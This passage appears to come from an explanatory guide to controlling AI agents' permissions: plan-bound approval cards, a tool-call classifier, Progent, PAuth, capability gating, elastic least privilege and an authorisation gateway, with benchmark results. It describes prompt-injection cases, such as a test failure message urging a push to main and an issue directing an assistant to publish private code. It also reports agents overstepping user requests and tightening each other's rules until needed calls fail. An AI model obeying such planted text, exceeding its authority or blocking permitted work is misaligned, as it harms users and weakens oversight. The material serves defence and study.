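  upgrade        run npm install (downloads packages and runs their code)
  upgrade        use the large model
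  pull_request   push to agent/httpkit-3 in the shop repository
  pull_request   open a pull request

Combined effect
  Text from downloaded packages can reach the pull request.

Plan:       sha256 4f1c...a97e
```

The card reduces the frozen plan's 24 values to four lines of extra authority. If the planner had given the test step to the publisher, the plan would look almost the same, but the card would also list pushing under `test`. The runtime can work out the combined effect from the order of the steps, because a step that downloads outside material comes before one that publishes.

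Trusted code has to produce the approval card, because a manipulated planner writing its own card could leave out the line the person most needs to see. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) build their cards from the stored action and put any explanation from the agent in a separate area marked as untrusted.

The last line of the card connects the approval to one plan. A hash is a short value that software computes from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different hash. The runtime computes it from the frozen plan and checks it again before execution:

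```python
def approve(frozen, request, default):
    digest = sha256(canonical_json(frozen))
    card = render_card(request, beyond(default, frozen), digest)
    require(ask_owner(card) == "approve")
    return Approval(digest, expires=in_one_hour(), used=False)

def execute(frozen, approval):
    require(sha256(canonical_json(frozen)) == approval.digest)
    require(not approval.used and not approval.expired())
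    approval.used = True
    run(frozen)
```

`canonical_json` writes the plan in one fixed form, so reordering its fields doesn't change the hash. The approval works once and expires, which prevents an agent from reusing yesterday's approval to push again today.

European payment rules follow the same principle. The code that confirms a remote payment must be tied to a specific amount and payee, and changing either makes it invalid. Agent software is often less strict. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent runtimes and could test eight for this property. In four of the eight, the action could still be changed after a person had approved it.

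For a saved workflow, the hash should cover the script, its inputs and the subagent definitions it uses. An edited `release-audit` would then need a new approval, which approval by name does not require. However, correcting a typo in a prompt would also trigger a new request. The runtime can keep that review short by showing what changed and whether the list of extra authority is the same.

The hash guarantees only that the runtime starts the plan the person approved. It doesn't make the plan safe, and it can't cover prompts that a script computes later.

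### Review by a classifier

Claude Code's `auto` mode allows reading files and editing code inside the project without review, but sends shell commands, web requests and new subagents to a classifier. The classifier's fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the action before deciding.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, or the tool results, where injected instructions usually appear.

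Delegation complicates this design because, inside a subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. A classifier that looked only at the subagent would treat that instruction as the user's request, and almost anything the subagent did to carry it out would seem authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task when the main agent delegates it, while it's still clear that the agent chose it. The classifier checks again when the subagent finishes, in case something the subagent read has misled it.

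A prompt in a workflow script may include text from outside. Suppose a test in the new httpkit fails with a message telling developers to push the fix straight to the main branch, and the script copies that message into the repair prompt. If the classifier treated the prompt as the user's request, the push would appear to have the user's consent. Claude Code marks such prompts as computed by the script, so the classifier has to check what the user wrote for consent.

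Anthropic first tested the classifier on 10,000 of its employees' ordinary tool calls and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls and missed 17% of the real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it took "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history.

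The classifier did far better than people on the dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers. It blocked 89% of them, including 800 that a tester had approved, and allowed only 6 that a tester had refused. Real sessions provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in `auto` mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

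The accuracy of automated reviewers also depends on the information they are given. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they were given the agent's description of an action, and 98% when they were given a card from trusted code. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

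Passing doubtful cases from a model to a person doesn't reliably combine the strengths of both. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions. In one group, a model reviewed the actions first and correctly referred all seven to the participants, who approved 46% of them. People who decided on every action themselves approved 40% of the seven. Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, since one of the seven was a harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight, and at least 84% of each group allowed it.

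A classifier is therefore a better choice than a tired person for the hundreds of small decisions in a long run, but a weaker one for a single action that is hard to undo. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In the httpkit job, the classifier could review the editor's shell commands, while a person approves the short card at the start and reads the code changes before the publisher pushes them.

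## Letting a model propose or request permissions

Approving a plan before it starts works only if someone already knows what the plan will need. Suppose the httpkit upgrade is half done when the editor finds that version 3 moved its encryption code into a separate package on another registry. The runtime blocks that registry, so the step stops. The planner couldn't have listed the extra access, because it hadn't read the documentation that mentions it.

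An attacker who wants the editor to install a malicious package could plant the same story in the release notes. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent* that genuine needs and attacks both reach an agent through the text that its tools return. The real upgrade fails if a runtime never widens a grant, but the attack succeeds if the runtime widens the grant whenever the model requests it. Several designs try to avoid both results by letting a model propose limits or request permissions while something else decides whether to widen them.

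### Why a model may narrow its own authority

A model can safely give up permissions, for the same reason that attenuation is safe when one agent delegates to another. If someone has manipulated the model, the worst it can do by giving up permissions is make the job fail. Adding permissions can cause harm outside the job, so a person or a rule that the model can't change must decide whether to allow it.

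The runtime therefore needs a reliable way to tell narrowing from widening. In Progent, a policy is a list of rules about tool names and their arguments. If A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Progent checks for expansions with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. The comparison doesn't use a language model, so an attacker can't change the result with persuasive text.

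For the httpkit job, it would classify some possible changes as follows:

| Proposed change | Classification |
|---|---|
| Allow pushes only to `agent/httpkit-3`, instead of to any branch beginning with `agent/` | Narrowing |
| Write the same rules in a different way | Narrowing, because no new call is possible |
| Allow downloads from a second registry | Expansion |
| Remove permission to push and allow downloads from a second registry | Expansion, although the number of permissions stays the same |

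Narrowing permissions can still harm the user. The agents tested by Xu and colleagues, for example, tightened each other's rules until required calls failed. The model also needs approval to regain a permission it has dropped, so an injected instruction could get it to give up the push permission just before the publisher needs it.

### How Progent writes and updates a policy

A language model writes Progent's first policy from the user's request and the list of available tools. After each tool call, a model decides whether the result might require a new policy. It doesn't see the result when deciding, so text planted in the result can't affect the decision. If an update might be necessary, the model then reads the result and proposes a policy, which the solver compares with the current one.

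Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes permission to read email and post to Slack, an expansion that needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that name, and the change takes effect automatically. One of the messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If the model is misled into proposing permission to send email, the solver reports another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

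The main tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, banking, travel and Slack tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. With GPT-4o both running the agent and writing the policies, the results depended on how Progent handled updates:

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
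| Every expansion denied automatically | Slightly under 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The headline result of 1.0% comes from the setting that approves every expansion, where the solver blocks nothing. It therefore mostly measures how well GPT-4o wrote policies while attackers tried to mislead it. This is encouraging because a user who always clicks "yes" would do about as well. The 0% result assumes a reviewer with strong security awareness, and the approval studies in the previous section give little reason to expect one.

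On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), Progent reduced successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. On AgentDojo, three kinds of attack designed to manipulate the policy updates raised the success rate only slightly, even when every expansion was approved.

Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a person would rarely have to decide on one. The share may be low partly because the researchers allowed non-sensitive reading tools from the start. Coding agents may need more approvals, because they discover what they need as they work and it is harder to write rules for shell commands than for bank transfers.

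A refused request doesn't have to end the step. Progent gives the agent the reason for the refusal and tells it to try other tools or arguments. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su et al., 2025) suggests that an agent whose request to disclose data seems unjustified should ask the user for an explicit justification instead of failing. For the second registry, the runtime could ask the owner one question and let the editor finish whatever doesn't depend on the new package.

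### Checking calls against the user's request

Another approach gives the agent no part in deciding permissions. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, in which the service that receives a call works out what the user's request should lead to. If a user asks for a transfer of $100 to Bob, OAuth would typically give the agent permission to make transfers in general, while PAuth tries to allow only the transfer the user requested.

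Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. Chase's own language model translates the request into an expression for the call that Chase should receive:

`Chase.transfer(user, citi, Citi.getBalance(user) / 4)`

If Citi reports a balance of $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. A payment of $101, or of $100 to someone else, triggers a question to the user. Citi signs the balance together with a record of where it came from, to keep the agent from inventing a balance. PAuth calls this signed package an "envelope", but the term here does not mean an owner's limit on authority.

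PAuth uses a language model only once per task, to translate the request into an expression. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against that expression and refuses any that don't match, so Sharma and colleagues expect most translation errors to cause unnecessary questions. In tests with 100 ordinary tasks and 634 malicious calls, PAuth accepted every task and blocked every malicious call. Approving each call by hand would have been tedious, since 44 of the tasks needed at least three calls.

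PAuth works best when a request determines which calls to make. The publisher's step in the httpkit plan fits quite well, since a service could check the repository and branch, but the editor's step doesn't, because "fix the calls that break" doesn't determine which lines should change. PAuth also needs each service to cooperate by running a language model and checking the signed values.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) avoids translation in its experiment by supplying a reviewed list of permitted actions and resources for every task. The model can't write or expand the list, and a service checks each call against it. This approach is easier to trust, but someone has to prepare a list for each new task, which is impractical for one-off requests.

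### Hiding tools until a step needs them

Limits can also change from step to step. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes Risk-Aware Causal Gating, which controls which tools a model can see and call. The developer records what each tool needs, what it produces and how risky it is. A tool that can change something is available only if it lies on a path to the goal and the runtime has the required authorisation on record.

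In the httpkit job, the push tool could stay hidden until the runtime had recorded `push_approved`. A prompt injection in the release notes couldn't make the editor push, because the editor wouldn't have the tool. Once the tool appeared, the gate wouldn't prevent someone from manipulating the tool's arguments.

The runtime chooses between possible paths with a simple score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

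Low-risk tools add 0 to the total risk, medium-risk tools add 1 and high-risk tools add 4. At the default λ of 2, one high-risk tool adds as much to the score as eight extra steps, so the runtime picks a safe route over a high-risk one that is a few steps shorter. The owner can change λ without relabelling the tools.

On the benchmark built for this method, the gate stopped all targeted attempts to trigger high-risk tools, and the agents could still complete tasks that needed authorisation. Tests with seven hosted models showed the same pattern. The benchmark assumes correct labels, so an owner with hundreds of tools would have to label each one correctly.

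### When the request itself has been manipulated

Each of these defences relies on information that the attacker can't change. Progent assumes that the user's request is harmless. If an attacker has added an instruction to it, the first policy may already permit the attack, and the solver has no earlier policy to compare it with. PAuth assumes that the interface shows the real task and that the user reviews it carefully. Iyer and Babu found that their defence failed when an injection could forge an authorisation record.

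Users can introduce such text, for example by pasting an issue from a public website into their request. Plans add another problem because the planner or its script writes each subagent's request. If the runtime derived the httpkit repair agent's permissions from its prompt, a test failure message copied into that prompt could help create new permissions.

The runtime should therefore derive permissions from what the user typed and treat prompts for subagents as outside text. It also needs limits that don't depend on the request. Progent lets an owner write general rules that apply before the task's policy, so a call these rules forbid stays forbidden even if someone has manipulated the request.

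Those general rules can also be too permissive. If a general rule explicitly allows a call, Progent doesn't consult the policy for the task. So if an owner's general rules allow all pushes, the model's narrower rule for one branch won't restrict them. It is safer to use general rules mainly for bans.

### Elastic least privilege

The elastic least privilege proposal from Parkinson and colleagues, published in October 2026, lets the runtime grant many requests automatically. It sets three levels of authority:

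- The baseline is the small amount of authority that the agent always holds.
- The envelope is the owner's fixed outer limit, as in earlier sections.
- The ceiling forbids certain combinations, even if each permission in them is within the envelope.

The ceiling addresses the harmful combinations of permitted actions that tool lists still allow. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and list limiting an agent's combined permissions as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

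In the proposal's main example, the ceiling forbids one session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and an external or state-changing channel. An agent that reads a stranger's comments and a private file therefore can't publish anything. Giving up access to the file doesn't lift the restriction, because the file's contents may still be in the agent's context. The session keeps a record of all three properties until the system discards that context, and subagents inherit the record.

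Each permission above the baseline has a time limit, which Parkinson and colleagues call a lease. A trusted program, the issuer, sets the maximum lease by dividing a constant by the permission's weight. With a constant of 60 minutes and weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, the maximum leases are 60, 20 and just under 7 minutes. The issuer withdraws the permission when the lease ends, unless the planner has already returned it.

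Extra permissions draw on a budget for as long as an agent holds them, and the budget refills over time. If it reaches zero, the issuer withdraws all the extra permissions. Subagents share one budget, so a planner can't increase it by starting more agents.

### What the httpkit plan would cost

The cost per minute is:

cost = 1/(1 − φ) × the sum of (h × w)

Here w is the weight of each permission above the baseline. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent has made other requests recently. φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session has already accumulated. With three properties, the multiplier 1/(1 − φ) works out as follows:

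| Properties in the session | φ | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| Two | 2/3 | 3 |
| All three | 1 | None; the issuer refuses the request |

Assume that the shop repository is public and contains nothing sensitive. The baseline lets agents read the code and run the tests. The editor needs to read from the package registry, which brings in untrusted input, and to write to the working copy. The publisher needs to write to the public repository, which is an external channel. Leaving h at 1 for now, and assuming that each agent returns its permissions when it finishes, the plan costs:

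| Step | Extra permissions | Weights | Multiplier | Cost per minute | Minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | Read the registry, write the working copy | 1 + 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| Test | None | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Pull request | Write to the public repository | 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 18 |

The whole plan totals 78 units. If the planner requested all three permissions at the start and kept them for 17 minutes, the weights would add up to 7 and the multiplier would stay at 3, giving 21 units a minute, or 357 in total. Both versions do the same work, but the second gives the editor permission to publish while it is reading release notes.

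The planner might also ask to change the repository's settings so that it can push straight to the main branch. This administrative permission has a weight of 9, which would raise the last step's rate from 9 to 36 units a minute.

Repeated requests slightly increase the number of units the staged plan uses. With the proposal's sample settings, the editor's two requests raise h to about 1.35 for the publisher's request 15 minutes later. The last step then uses about 12 units a minute, for a total of about 84. Requesting permissions only when needed still uses far fewer units than holding them all from the start.

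The result also depends on how the owner labels the permissions. If the shop repository were private, reading it would add sensitive data to the session, and the upgrade step would use 12 units a minute. If the owner also labelled a push as a state-changing channel, the issuer would refuse the last step, however many units were available. An ordinary upgrade of a private project would then need a one-time exception, or a trusted process that passes a cleaned result to a separate session. In the proposal's example, only writes to public repositories have that label, so the push would go ahead.

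### What the planner sees and what the issuer enforces

Before choosing a tool, the planner can check how much the tool's permissions would add to the current penalty. It can also check how much of the penalty comes from permissions it isn't using, and return those permissions. If the issuer refuses a request, it gives the reason and any alternative with a lower penalty. With this information, a planner could decide to read a file before requesting permission to change it, or to have the editor return its access before the tests begin.

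Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this by simulating an attack on a coding assistant. An issue in a public repository contains instructions for the assistant to collect its user's private code and publish it. The assistant requests access to one private repository per minute. Each request uses more of the budget than the last, and the issuer can't grant the ninth from what remains, so it refers that request to the owner. The owner eventually sees a single request for 22 private repositories, made while the assistant was supposed to be summarising issues.

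By the time the budget runs out, the assistant has had access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each. The ceiling prevents it from publishing their contents during or after that access. The budget alone would not have stopped the theft, since an agent can publish a file in seconds.

The budget limits how much authority an agent can hold over time. In the example, it holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. If each extra permission's weight is multiplied by the minutes it is held, the total over an hour that starts with a full budget can be at most 900, unless the owner adds more units. That is equivalent to holding one writing permission for five hours, or five of them for one hour. When the multiplier is 3, the limit falls to 300.

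These guarantees hold however the planner behaves, provided that the labels are correct, the issuer can revoke the credentials, and the issuer controls every route by which the agent can act. If a tool server has its own access token that the issuer doesn't know about, the calculated limits no longer bound what the agent can do.

Elastic least privilege has not been tested in experiments, and Parkinson and colleagues chose the values in their simulation to illustrate the model. Nobody has shown that planners respond to the costs. A planner might ignore them or save budget by leaving the task unfinished. The displayed costs could also help an attacker find sensitive data, and an attacker could drain the budget to block legitimate work. The proposed first study would compare agents given no signal, a prompt to prefer narrow permissions, visible costs alone, and visible costs with an enforced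 budget. Until someone runs that study, the ceiling and the time limits are better reasons to adopt the design than the costs.

### What restriction costs

The Agentic Principal Chain provides some measurements of the cost of restricting agents. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes it as a gateway outside the model that allows a call only if it passes six checks:

1. The agent has a verified identity in the chain of delegation.
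2. The call is within the delegated scope and budget, and doesn't complete a forbidden combination with earlier calls.
3. The authorisation belongs to this task and version of the policy.
4. A high-impact call has an approval for exactly that action.
5. The gateway can record the call in a log.
6. The call fits the purpose declared at the start of the session.

To measure the effect on ordinary work, Muruaga ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 combinations of a user's task and an attack from AgentDojo. In the strict setting, the gateway denied every call that needed approval. In the interactive setting, the test simulated a person's approval for calls that had failed only the approval check. The figures are averages over three runs:

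| Tasks completed | Combinations | No gateway | Strict | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 560 | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 144 | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 140 | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack | 105 | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Completion fell by 13.9 percentage points in the strict setting and by 8.6 in the interactive one, where simulated approval recovered 5.3 points. Agents completed about 84% of the tasks without the gateway, so the strict setting lost roughly one in six of the tasks they would otherwise have finished. The other checks caused the remaining loss, which an available and cooperative person would not have prevented.

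A separate test with Claude Haiku 4.5 measured what the gateway blocked. The test inserted the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would resist. Across 609 combinations, the rate of data exfiltration fell from 75–100%, depending on the kind of task, to 0%. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as creating false calendar entries.

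Eighteen attacks got through. Fourteen used the same type of action as the user's task, so the purpose check couldn't distinguish them from it. The other four deleted files after reading them, a combination the policy didn't forbid. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, the gateway stopped all 544 attempts to steal data but let through 60.4% of attacks that needed only one harmful call within the agent's permissions. Removing one forbidden pair from the policy let 39.9% of the data theft attempts succeed, so one omission by the owner can undo much of the protection.

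The evaluation has 3,154 instances but fewer distinct cases, because the two AgentDojo groups overlap. Muruaga, an independent researcher, designed both the gateway and the 43 additional attack and control cases, and no outside team tried to break the gateway. Muruaga discloses work with OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and the AIUC Consortium, whose publications the paper cites, and says the research doesn't represent them. The code and data are public.

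Each kind of task also had its own configuration. Muruaga corrected software faults and unworkable rules before the final runs, so an owner who installs the gateway without similar preparation may see more tasks fail.

The loss doesn't seem specific to this gateway. In a comparison with an earlier version of Progent and hand-written policies, both systems blocked all the attacks. Progent's agents completed 88.5% of the workspace tasks and 59.7% of the banking tasks, slightly more than agents did under the interactive setting of the Agentic Principal Chain. If the results without a defence also apply to Progent's version of the benchmark, Progent lost about 8 and 9 points respectively. Shi and colleagues found no such loss with their set-up, so an owner should measure the loss on real tasks before relying on either result.

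### Four designs compared

None of these evaluations compares fixed limits, personal approval, automatic grants and planner-chosen authority on the same tasks. The strict and interactive settings partly compare fixed limits with personal approval, while the case for automatic grants rests mostly on argument. The study of over-privileged tool selection suggests how planner-chosen authority would work without an attacker. The table is based on this evidence and on how each design works, assuming that ordinary code enforces any limits.

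| Design | Reviewability | Interruptions | Task completion | Worst-case harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | High; the owner can read every limit before the run | None | Good for familiar jobs, poor when a job needs something new | Everything within the fixed limits, which may be too broad |
| Requests approved by a person | High for one clear request, lower after many | Most; steps wait for an answer | Better than fixed limits if someone is available | Anything a tired or misled person can approve |
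| Automatic grants within an envelope | Moderate; the owner can read the envelope and the log, but can't predict which grants a run will use | Few, mainly for requests that exceed the budget or envelope | Probably high for needs that the owner anticipated, but untested for the elastic design | Everything in the envelope, reduced by time limits and a ceiling on combinations |
| Planner-chosen authority | Low; the limits change with every plan | None | Probably highest without an attack | Everything that the runtime's credentials can reach |
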